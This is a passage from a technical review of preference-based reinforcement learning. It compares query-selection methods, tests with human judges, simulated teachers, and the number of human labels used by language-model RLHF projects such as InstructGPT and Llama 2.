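plus whatever error the value network adds. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can shift the estimate by at most 1. Errors about behavior the policy never produces don't enter the bound at all.

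However, the bound covers only the value of the current policy. To improve, the agent must also evaluate actions it rarely takes. Suppose a robot once managed a clumsy first step, but an early reward model scored it too low. The robot may then have stopped trying to step, and recency sampling would never select that kind of step for comparison again unless the robot repeated it while exploring.

Hu and colleagues reply that exploring the environment differs from exploring old clips. QPA leaves exploration of the environment to SAC, which rewards varied actions, and uses the labels to judge what SAC finds. QPA performed worse when they removed the reward for varied actions. This answers the objection for tasks in which varied actions are enough to find better behavior, but they would hardly ever be enough in the combination lock.

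The recent buffer can also be too small. When it held only five runs, performance sometimes failed to improve, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the clips may have been too similar. On a task where the four-legged robot had to run, a buffer of 50 runs contained too many clips from outdated policies.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure relevance more directly. Their method, PoLiCER, favors clips that the current policy is likely to produce, so an old clip can qualify if the robot still behaves that way. They warn that such queries alone give guidance that is too local. The reward model overfits to early feedback, and the agent then overestimates the value of some behavior. PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model and the value network selectively, using the value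 network's outputs to decide when. It outperformed earlier methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks, but it depends on the resets as well as the queries.

Other results suggest that query-policy misalignment is only part of the problem. The on-policy agents of 2017 discarded old runs, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods don't have this misalignment, yet disagreement sampling was unreliable for those agents too. In the *SENIOR* experiments on six manipulation tasks, QPA and PEBBLE both averaged 53% success after a million steps. QPA did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% to 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% to 60%).

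*LEMUR*, which learns from several teachers, does the opposite of QPA and draws its pairs of clips at random from the buffer that the agent filled during unsupervised pretraining. Its agents still performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true rewards, although the default budget on the cheetah task was 3,900 labels per teacher. Perhaps broad queries work when labels are plentiful, and asking about current behavior matters more when they are scarce. This is untested, because no experiment here varied the label budget and the source of the clips together on LEMUR's tasks.

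### Clear motion and promising behavior

SENIOR's selection rule doesn't consult the reward model. It looks for clips in which the robot visibly does something, and pairs that are easy to tell apart:

1. It draws pairs at random and measures how tightly the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. A gripper that hovers in one place gives a dense cluster.
2. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most spread-out positions.
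3. It finds the main axis of motion in each clip and compares the two axes by their cosine, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. It shows the pairs with the lowest values.

The formula can distinguish reaching sideways from lifting, but not, by itself, reaching left from reaching right, because a main axis has no front or back end.

SENIOR combines this rule with an exploration bonus for gripper positions that are common in the labeled clips but that the agent seldom visits. Adding both raised average success from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN. The label budget was 250 on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two, with five runs each.

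Each part alone also improved on MRN. The selection rule mattered most on the door-lock task, and the exploration bonus mattered most on the handle-press task. On the door-lock task, the combination reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

SENIOR was designed to select pairs that people could judge easily, but the teacher in these experiments was a program that read the true reward and could judge any pair easily. The gains must therefore have come from something other than easier judgments. Clips with more motion usually differ more in ways that affect reward, which makes each label more informative. The method might help more with human judges, or large movements might confuse them.

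UBP2 favors pairs in which one clip looks promising. Nabail and colleagues score each pair by the average of the reward models' predictions plus their standard deviation, then rank candidates from the whole replay buffer. In the four-pair example, C scores 0.99 and B scores 0.93, so the rule picks C, the walk and the fall, even though the three models' predictions for that pair already agree. The score also depends on which clip comes first. If the fall came first, C would score 0.03, the lowest of the four.

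Despite this, the rule accounted for about half of UBP2's gain, and removing it lowered success on all ten tasks. More than a third of that drop came from one task, Sweep Into, where success fell from 36% to 11% with large variation between runs. A clip that all the models rate as better is often a good one, so the rule may work by keeping the labels close to behavior worth learning.

Nabail and colleagues also tried disagreement sampling and entropy sampling in place of their rule, and both did worse on difficult tasks. With entropy sampling, success on Door Open averaged 0.1%. Entropy sampling had been among the best rules on B-Pref's four-legged robot, so how selection rules rank on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict how they rank on another.

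### Longer clips or better-chosen clips

In LEMUR's experiments, clip length mattered more than the rule for selecting pairs, and replacing random pairs with entropy sampling brought only a modest gain. This agrees with the 2017 finding that longer clips provide more information per label.

Longer clips reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't necessarily save a person's time. A simulated teacher compares 50-step clips as quickly as 10-step ones, but a human judge takes longer to watch them. A better selection rule adds no viewing time, so a modest gain from selection may help a human judge as much as a larger gain from longer clips.

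### Behavior the agent has never produced

Selection rules of this kind can choose only among behaviors the agent has already produced. If a method draws ten candidate pairs per query, as the 2017 method did, selection can make a rare kind of pair at most ten times as common among the queries.

For the robot arm carrying coffee, suppose again that one practice clip in 100 shows the cup upright. A session of 70 queries would start from 700 candidate pairs, about 14 of which would include such a clip. A perfect selection rule would choose all 14, while random sampling would choose one or two. In the 20-step combination lock, the chance that any of 700 random candidate pairs contains a success is about 0.13%, and if none does, no rule can select one.

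UBP2 searches the whole buffer, which removes the tenfold cap, but it can still select only from the behaviors the buffer contains. Only about two of 200 clips from a short practice phase would show the upright cup. A rule could put those two in every query, but the reward model would still be trained on only two examples of the behavior the person wants.

The selection rules also have the least information at the start of training, when an agent without a prior most needs them. Before the first label, the reward models have only random weights, so their disagreement reflects nothing about the task. For this reason, even the disagreement version in the navigation experiment drew its first pair at random. Selection that relies on a reward model can improve later sessions, but not the labels collected in the first.

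The agent has to act differently to produce better candidates for comparison. SENIOR uses an exploration bonus for this, UBP2 uses its planner, and Driss and colleagues train separate agents. With UBP2's query rule switched on, average success was between 68% and 73% when the planner used only one of its three uncertainty bonuses, and 76% when it used all three. Nabail and colleagues did not test the query rule with all three bonuses switched off, so their results don't show how much the rule could achieve with an agent that never explored deliberately.

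## Tests with human judges

If one robot lurches forward 10.0 centimeters before it falls and another lurches 10.1, a program with access to the true reward will always rank the two clips correctly, but a person would probably see two identical falls. Experiments with perfect simulated teachers can therefore understate the problems that random behavior causes.

Only tests with people can measure this bias. There are few of them, and in most of them the judges were the researchers themselves.

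### How close is too close to call

The most controlled test is in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025). Five participants each judged the same 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. A reference video showed the target posture, with the body level and 45 cm off the ground. Participants picked the video in each pair that was closer to the reference or answered "can't decide", taking about seven seconds per answer.

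The candidates came from 25 policies, one for each combination of five heights (29 to 61 cm) and five tilts (−8 to 8 degrees). The researchers gave each candidate an error $e$ and each pair a difference $d$:

$$e=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{|\text{height}-45|}{40}+\frac{|\text{tilt}|}{20}\right),\qquad d=|e_1-e_2|.$$

A level robot at 53 cm and a robot at 45 cm that tilts by 4 degrees both have an error of 0.14. They look different, but $d$ is zero because they are equally far from the target. Between a robot that matches the target exactly and one that stands at 61 cm and tilts by 4 degrees, $d$ is 0.42.

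When $d$ was low, participants answered "can't decide" for about 60% of pairs. When $d$ was above 0.4, all five could decide every time. When they chose, they agreed with the formula more than 80% of the time at every level of $d$, and always when $d$ exceeded 0.3.

So for every 100 of the closest pairs, a learner gets about 40 answers, at least 32 of them correct. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the learner gets at least 0.11 bits per query, not counting any information from "can't decide" responses. A program that always answered correctly would provide 1 bit per query, up to nine times as much.

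Some of the disagreements may not have been mistakes, because participants could weigh height and tilt as they liked, whereas the formula weights them equally. The conditions also made judging easier. Every policy had learned to walk forward at about one meter per second, so nobody had to compare two falls, and the reference stayed on screen.

Mu and colleagues ran a similar test for S-EPOA, in which the agent practices distinct skills before asking for labels. Acting as the judges themselves, they watched 1.5-second clips from four locomotion tasks and judged 60 pairs at each of the return differences of 500, 100 and 10. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. A difference of 500 must refer to whole runs, because a 50-step clip in these tasks can earn at most 50. Some mismatches may therefore have occurred because a short clip did not represent the run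 it came from.

### Query rules that pick the hardest pairs

Disagreement sampling can make this problem worse. Mu and colleagues analyzed a case in which each reward model estimates a clip's return as the true value plus a random error, with the same typical error size for every clip. Disagreement is then highest for pairs of clips with equal returns. In their approximation, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average predicted probability that the better clip wins. A pair with $p=0.9$ has 36% as much disagreement as a tied pair. Real reward models tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar behavior, so high disagreement can also indicate that a clip shows something new.

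A later test used a program that answered at random when the returns of two runs differed by less than 30% of the recent average. On a two-legged running task, the program could distinguish only 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement sampling, compared with 46% of those chosen by S-EPOA's own rule, which favors pairs of skills with different expected returns. On the four-legged walking task, the figures were 36% and 38%.

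The researchers also judged queries from S-EPOA and three other methods, including PEBBLE and SURF. Their answers matched the true reward most often on S-EPOA's queries. They gave only 60 labels per method on each task, so a match rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. S-EPOA's agents had practiced for 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps before the first label, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE's. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing that practice makes clips easier for people to judge, but the methods also differed in the kind of practice and the query rule.

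In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) went further and trained policies on the human answers. Their method learns from recorded behavior, so its agents don't explore. It represents each clip as a point, and moves two points apart if the judge could rank the clips and closer together if not. It then favors pairs at distances where the judge has often given clear answers. The researchers again served as judges, giving 100 labels in each of three runs on a two-legged walking task. They compared CLARIFY with OPRL, which uses disagreement sampling.

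| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judges could rank | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average return | 421 | 266 |

For every 100 queries, CLARIFY yielded about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and OPRL about 36 correct and 18 wrong. If both answers had been equally likely beforehand, CLARIFY would have gained 0.28 bits per query and OPRL 0.04. The real gap is probably smaller, because a reward model can often predict the answer to a clear pair, but the estimate still shows that a modest drop in accuracy can remove most of the information in a label.

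CLARIFY reached a return of 796 on the same task with 200 labels from a program that skipped close pairs. The human runs had half as many labels, so the judges can't account for the whole shortfall.

Showing only the clearest pairs can reduce success. When Mu and colleagues had CLARIFY select only pairs at the distances most associated with clear answers, success with a simulated teacher fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. They suggest that the selected queries were too similar.

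The researchers also had to improve the recorded behavior for several tasks, because every method might otherwise have failed with a teacher that skipped close pairs. This supports the worry about poor starting behavior, although the teacher in those experiments was a program rather than a person.

### Comparing separately trained policies

Kadokawa and colleagues blame the shortage of clear pairs on the way agents usually learn. Each policy is a small revision of the one before, so its clips resemble earlier clips even after the reward model has changed. DAPPER instead trains a new policy from scratch after each update:

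1. A new policy trains on the current reward model until it stops improving, and joins a collection of earlier policies.
2. The judge compares clips of the new policy with clips of earlier ones, ten pairs at a time, and may answer "can't decide".
3. The reward model learns from the clear answers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict which pairs the judge can decide.
4. The next policy starts from random weights. Its reward gives a weight of 0.4 to the judge's predicted preference and 0.6 to the predicted chance that the judge could tell it apart from earlier policies.

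The discriminator also has a very small effect on which earlier policy the judge sees. At the setting the researchers used, their formula makes the easiest comparison about 0.1% more likely than the hardest. Almost all of the discriminator's benefit must therefore come from the reward in step 4.

For the training experiments, the researchers replaced the participants with a program that answered "can't decide" whenever $d$ was below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. At 0.4, methods that drew both clips from a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 queries. DAPPER succeeded, and a version without the discriminator's reward needed more than three times as many queries. DAPPER still beat the single-policy baseline when the program gave a preference for every pair, so varied behavior helped even without the limits of human perception. DAPPER also failed when the threshold was well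 above the range seen in people.

DAPPER needs fewer labels because it uses more computation. Training each new policy took 12 to 13 minutes, while a person would need about 70 seconds to answer the ten queries that follow. The researchers estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods, which is still hundreds. They ran policies from the simulator on a physical robot, but did not train a robot from start to finish with human answers.

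One experiment used a judge that had to look at the videos. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, compared the robots' height and tilt in three frames from each clip. With single-policy queries, it couldn't decide on 47% of pairs and was right on 62% of the rest, and the robot learned almost nothing. With DAPPER's queries, it couldn't decide on 24% of pairs and was right on 85% of the rest, and the robot reached the target posture. The same judge's accuracy therefore depended on how the clips were produced. However, GPT-5 is not a substitute for a human judge, since people can see motion that three frames leave out.

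### People who trained agents from start to finish

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors judged an agent's behavior from its first random movements onward. On the robot tasks, their labels were clearly better than those of a program that applied the true reward without error only on Ant, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. This instruction turned out to be more useful than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

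On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels gave results similar to about 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues list several possible causes: contractors made errors, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and they worked at uneven rates, so labels could cluster around a narrow range of behavior.

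These results limit how much tests with a perfect simulated teacher can understate the effect of human shortcomings. If 700 human labels are as useful as 350 simulated ones, as on the worst of the robot tasks, human shortcomings of every kind together waste half the labels. Even if the human labels for the 175 comparisons of untrained behavior were useless and the simulated labels for them were fully useful, that would directly account for only half of the loss. In the Atari games, the 500 opening comparisons could directly account for less than a quarter of the loss.

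The limit applies only to the difference between human and simulated judges. Both judged an agent that started by acting randomly, so the comparison can't show problems that affected both, such as clips with no relevant differences. Early confusion could also cause later losses by teaching the agent a poor policy. These estimates are rough because each human result comes from a single run.

In tests with human judges, Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017. They also taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Each clip lasted one second, and no behavior took more than an hour of human time.

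The trainers were the authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and could choose their answers accordingly. PEBBLE also differed from the 2017 method in more than its practice phase, and the two papers had no common standard for a good backflip. Most importantly, nobody trained the same agent without the unsupervised practice. The drop from 900 queries to 50 therefore can't show how much the practice helped, or whether random clips would have been hard to judge, which Lee and colleagues expected but didn't measure.

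In one of their tests, an agent trained on the true reward of a two-legged walking task got top scores while walking on one leg. With 200 human queries, it learned to use both. A simulated teacher would have missed this flaw because it judges behavior by that same reward.

### Programs that imitate human faults

B-Pref tries to make the program more human. Lee and colleagues start with a perfect teacher and add one fault at a time:

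- The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it often errs on close pairs and rarely on clear ones.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the pair.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer when both clips earn too little reward.
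- The tying teacher calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

On the four-legged walking task, agents did better with the skipping and tying teachers than with the perfect one. Wrong labels from the random and mistaken teachers often led to poor performance. Label smoothing, which aims to prevent overconfidence, helped only marginally with the mistaken teacher on a two-legged task.

A perfect teacher did not give the best results, probably because it picks a winner even when two clips are nearly equal. If one clip earns 10.1 and the other 10.0, picking the first pushes the reward model toward a large gap between them, while a tie pushes it toward equal rewards. A method can therefore also look worse with a perfect teacher than with a person who admits that two clips are too close to rank.

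The mistaken teacher's errors may harm learning more than a careful person's would, because it also reverses answers on clear pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the better clip a 99% chance of winning. A reversed answer then produces a training gradient 99 times as large as a correct one. If the model gives the better clip only a 52% chance, the two gradients are nearly equal in size, so correct answers mostly cancel occasional mistakes. In the DAPPER test, people's errors disappeared once the difference between clips was large. But errors on close pairs can still do harm, since the random teacher also makes most of its errors there and it still hurt performance.

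The skipping teacher is less like a person than it sounds, because its standard depends on how good the agent currently is. Its threshold, like the one for ties, is a tenth of the current policy's average return over a clip. If that average is only 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the teacher still ranks very poor behavior that a person waiting for a backflip might reject entirely. Mu and colleagues used a different rule for CLARIFY, in which the teacher skips pairs with similar returns, even if both clips are good.

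All the B-Pref agents were pretrained, including those that used the 2017 method, so the benchmark doesn't apply any of these faults to judgments of clips from an untrained network.

### Clips from an untrained agent

| Test | Judges | Behavior in the clips | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Mostly contractors | From an untrained network onward | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
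| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | The authors | After unsupervised practice | 50 to 200 per behavior |
| Mu and colleagues, S-EPOA | The authors | During training, after practice | 60 per method and task |
| Mu and colleagues, CLARIFY | The authors | Recorded earlier | 100 per run |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, DAPPER | Five participants | Trained walking policies | 105 per person |

Only the contractors in the 2017 study definitely judged clips from an untrained agent. Christiano and colleagues reported how well the resulting agents performed, but not how often the contractors called the early clips equal or answered "can't tell". So the claim that flailing robots confuse people remains largely untested. The tasks were also short and simple to explain, and researchers judging their own robots may notice differences that a newcomer would miss.

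A direct test would show people pairs of clips from each of three agents: one untrained, one that had practiced without labels, and one trained. The gap in true reward within pairs would need to be similar across agents. Otherwise, random clips might seem confusing only because their rewards were closer together. If people still did worse on the untrained agent's clips, then incoherent behavior would itself make clips harder to compare.

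Such a test would need about 200 answers for each kind of clip to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%. At seven seconds per answer, that is only about 23 minutes of judging for each kind, preferably spread over several people who did not build the robot.

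## Label counts reported by language-model projects

In 2017, a simulated robot starting from random weights learned one behavior from 700 human answers. Language-model projects have since used between 5,000 and 1.4 million, although their models could already write readable text before anyone compared two responses. A behavioral prior like this might be expected to reduce the number of labels needed. The counts are higher mainly because of differences in how much the labels had to cover, how fine the distinctions were and what each project counted as a label.

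### From cheerful sentences to chatbots

Ziegler and colleagues used two very different numbers of labels to train the same pretrained model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the tasks with fewer labels, labelers read an excerpt from a book and chose among four continuations, each about a sentence long. They picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. People preferred the continuations from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time in the first task and 86% in the second. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 choices did about as well, and performance fell only below 5,000, so 5,000 is probably close to the number these tasks needed with this method.

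Summarization took up to 60,000 choices by labelers. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, in which case many of the labels trained the model to suit that shortcut.

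In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labelers closely and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%.

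Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022 to handle almost any written request. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

Bai, Jones and colleagues reported about 162,000 comparisons collected at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). (This is not the Bai who wrote SEER and STAR.) Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. About 118,000 of the comparisons concerned helpfulness. In the other 44,000, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. In 57% of cases, crowdworkers preferred the final model to professional writers playing the assistant.

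Meta used far more comparisons in *Llama 2* (2023), 1,418,091 in total. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and said how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model.

### Labels that no person gave

Recent counts are harder to compare because many of the labels come from other models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already replaced some human judgments with AI feedback to make a model less harmful. People still wrote 135,296 helpfulness prompts for that project and made more than 18,000 comparisons just to test 24 versions of the models.

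*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes preference data that Meta's annotators produced, but its table gives percentages rather than a total count. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind on up to 200,000 choices. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback made all of these choices. The 200,000 does not include the human labels used to train that reward model.

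Open projects have moved in the same direction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used pairs chosen from answers that an AI judge had scored. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used no judge. They paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. A dataset built this way can contain any number of preference pairs without any judgments. Melikidze and colleagues tested a version with models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

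### The budgets side by side

Most language-model projects don't report how long each label took, but reading time gives a rough minimum. The estimates in the table assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute and three words for every four tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. They leave out time spent thinking or writing prompts.

This method can be checked against the labeling time reported by Stiennon and colleagues, whose comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took at least 111 seconds on average, while reading an average post and two summaries would take about 76 seconds. The labelers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post.

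| Project | Labels | Time per label | What the labels covered | Starting policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 per task | 3 to 5 s | One behavior | Random weights | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 per game | 3 to 5 s | One game | Random weights | Mixed |
| PEBBLE, tests with people | 50 to 200 per behavior | Under an hour in total | One behavior | Unsupervised practice | Backflip, pole swing, leg wave |
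| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 choices among four | About 27 s (estimate) | One style | GPT-2, tuned on books | Beat starting model 86% to 88% of the time |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 choices among four | Up to 150 s (estimate) | Summaries of one kind of text | GPT-2 | Mostly copied sentences |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | At least 111 s | Summaries of Reddit posts | Tuned on human-written summaries | Beat those summaries 61% of the time (1.3B model) |
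| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 rankings | Not reported | 33,000 varied prompts | GPT-3, tuned on demonstrations | Beat GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Bai and colleagues | 162,000 | About 29 s (estimate) | About 40,000 conversations | 52B model imitating a prompted assistant | Beat human writers 57% of the time |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | About 88 s (estimate) | Open-ended conversations | Tuned on 27,540 written examples | Reward models still improving with more labels |
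| Asghari and colleagues | Up to 200,000, all simulated | No human time | 200,000 varied prompts | Tuned Gemma 9B | Win rate still rising with more labels |

### One behavior or thousands of requests

Hopper's judges only had to convey that moving right is good and falling over is bad, while InstructGPT's customers made far more varied requests. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate these with invented prompts modeled on real ones, which ask for a story about a bear at the beach, five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, or the outline of a commercial for a Broadway play. Of the real requests, 46% were for new text, 12% were open questions and 11% were for brainstorming. The rest included chat, rewriting and summarizing. A label on the bear story gives little information about what makes career advice good, so a model meant for broad use needs labels on many kinds of request.

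Language-model projects also use labels for a different purpose, which is to choose among competent answers rather than to help a robot discover a competent behavior. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples of good answers in its prompt, people still preferred its output to InstructGPT's 29% of the time. Meta's researchers checked 180 examples and found that their model's answers, before any preference training, were often competitive with those written by annotators. A robot with random weights would almost never win a comparison with one that can run.

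A choice among four continuations carries at most two bits of information, so Ziegler and colleagues' 5,000 choices carried at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. That is about the size of 200 words of plain text. It is too little to learn English from, but it can be enough to make a model that already writes English write more cheerfully.

Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 labels on the single task of summarizing posts, about two thirds of which were about relationships, so breadth can't fully explain the label count. A more likely reason is that good summaries differ in small ways, and small differences take many more labels to estimate. Judges see large differences as a robot progresses from falling to walking, but mostly small ones between summaries from a model that is already close to human quality.

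### Dividing by tasks, pairs or hours

Even InstructGPT and one 2017 robot task can come out in either order, depending on the unit.

| Unit | One robot task | InstructGPT | InstructGPT relative to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from people | 700 | 33,000 | 47 times as many |
| Pairs those answers imply | 700 | 198,000 to 1.19 million | 280 to 1,700 times as many |
| Answers per use category, on average | 700 | 3,300 | 4.7 times as many |
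| Answers per prompt | 700 | 1 | One 700th as many |

The pair count is high because a ranking of four answers implies six pairs and a ranking of nine implies 36. Those pairs are far from independent. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry. Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.

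Dividing the label count by the number of prompts divides it too finely, because it treats each prompt as a separate task. A prompt is the language model's state, like the positions of a robot's joints, and a robot's labels aren't divided by the number of joint positions. The ten use categories are more sensible but still arbitrary. Extraction, the smallest named category, made up 1.9% of requests, or about 630 rankings if that share holds for the whole dataset. This is slightly fewer than the robot's 700 labels, but extraction covers many different tasks, such as pulling names out of an email or figures out of a report.

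It may be more useful to compare the two budgets by the number of separate tasks that would make them equal. That number is 47 for InstructGPT and about 2,000 for Meta's comparisons. It seems safe to say that InstructGPT handled more than 47 kinds of request that differ as much as running and hopping do. In the 2017 experiments, eight robot tasks and seven Atari games took 44,100 human labels in total, more than the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT, although each ranking took more work.

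A more basic problem with any per-task figure is that language-model tasks share labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts, yet their model also wrote good summaries of news articles. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but it could follow some instructions in other languages. In the 2017 experiments, each robot had its own reward model, so labels for Hopper did not help train Ant. Some of the language models' apparent efficiency per task therefore comes from sharing labels, and a robot trained on many tasks with one pretrained reward model might also benefit from this.

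Ranking the projects by human hours changes the order again. One robot task took less than an hour of judging, and one of Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks took about 38 hours by the reading estimate. Bai and colleagues collected two and a half times as many labels as Stiennon and colleagues, but reading them would have taken about 1,300 hours, compared with at least 2,000 for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Meta's comparisons come to about 35,000 hours, which is about 45,000 times the hours for one robot task, for 2,000 times as many labels.

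### Human work outside the count

A lot of human work went into the language models' starting policies and isn't counted in the label totals. Ouyang and colleagues first trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and Meta on 27,540 written examples. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model trained on well over 100,000 human-written summaries, more than the number of comparisons they collected. Writing an answer usually takes longer than choosing between two. All of these models had already been trained on billions of words that people wrote for other reasons.

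Bai and colleagues had no demonstration stage, but they first trained their reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using signals such as votes (*Decoding Alignment*, 2025). The 162,000 comparisons don't include this data. Meta added about 1.5 million public comparisons, two thirds of them from Stack Exchange, to its own.

Projects also differ in which answers they count. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so crowdworkers made more judgments than the reported total. Ziegler and colleagues collected answers from five labelers for each of 5% of their queries and counted every answer, so their 60,000 labels covered about 50,000 different queries. Reported sizes can differ even for the same public dataset. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports 92,000 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization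 data, while *Llama 2* reports 176,625. Stiennon and colleagues also released comparisons made for evaluation, which may explain part of the difference.

Disagreement between judges makes each language label less informative. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each labeler independently picks it with probability $q$. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives $q\approx 0.84$ and about 0.36 bits per label. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers 63% of the time. If both groups were equally reliable, $q$ was about 0.76 and each label carried about 0.20 bits. Errors at these rates raise the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly three to five compared with a judge who never errs. This factor is small compared with the gap between 700 and 1.4 million.

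On one part of the summarization data, taking the majority of three people's labels for each pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many labels. That gain doesn't necessarily justify the extra labeling, and Stiennon and colleagues usually asked only one person about each pair.

Money also affects when a project stops collecting labels. At the US minimum wage, which Christiano and colleagues used for their estimate, 35,000 hours would cost about $250,000. Meta surely paid more, but a large company can afford that even if the last half million labels bring only a small improvement. A university group with the same model and goal would have stopped much earlier and reported fewer labels.

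### Diminishing returns

The best evidence on the effect of extra labels comes from training reward models on different amounts of data. Stiennon and colleagues used 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, raising accuracy by one more point takes about 7,000 extra labels for a model trained on 8,000, and about 56,000 for a model trained on 64,000. Their labelers would have needed at least 1,700 hours to produce those 56,000 labels.

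Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern, with accuracy rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. Their reward models were less accurate when both answers were good, partly because two good answers tend to be close in quality, so comparisons get harder as the policy improves. Meta's reward models likewise predicted annotators' choices in 94% of safety comparisons where annotators rated one answer "significantly better", but in only 55% of those where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

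The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with the last batches of labels. *Llama 2* argues that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a weaker link in *Does RLHF Scale?*, after training more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. A better reward model was good at picking the best of several answers, but training the policy on its scores brought much smaller gains.

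Hou and colleagues gave the policy more than 200,000 prompts, and its scores on math and coding tests rose quickly and then leveled off, even as the predicted reward kept climbing. People sometimes cite this as evidence that more human feedback stops helping, but the experiment didn't quite test that, because a fixed reward model scored all the answers and the extra prompts brought no new judgments. More data did help when they varied the reward model's own training data, using 11,000 math questions with up to 40 solutions each. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions, and the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, though, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

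They also found that stronger starting policies gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that adding more newly collected prompts made the trained model noticeably worse, possibly because good prompts are scarce. Asghari and colleagues overstate Hou and colleagues' finding by treating it as one about preference data, but their own experiment did vary the number of preference labels. With standard offline RLHF, which collects every label on the starting model's responses, the win rate kept rising up to 200,000 simulated choices. They plotted the win rate against the number of choices on a logarithmic scale, where a steady gain from each doubling appears as a straight line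 instead of a curve that seems to flatten.

On a curve like that, no particular number of labels is enough. A project stops when further improvement isn't worth the cost of more labels, and the total it reports mostly reflects that decision. The total also depends on the algorithm. Asghari and colleagues matched the 200,000-label result with fewer than 20,000 labels by updating the model as labels arrived and choosing better pairs to label.

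### Why no ratio gives the prior's saving

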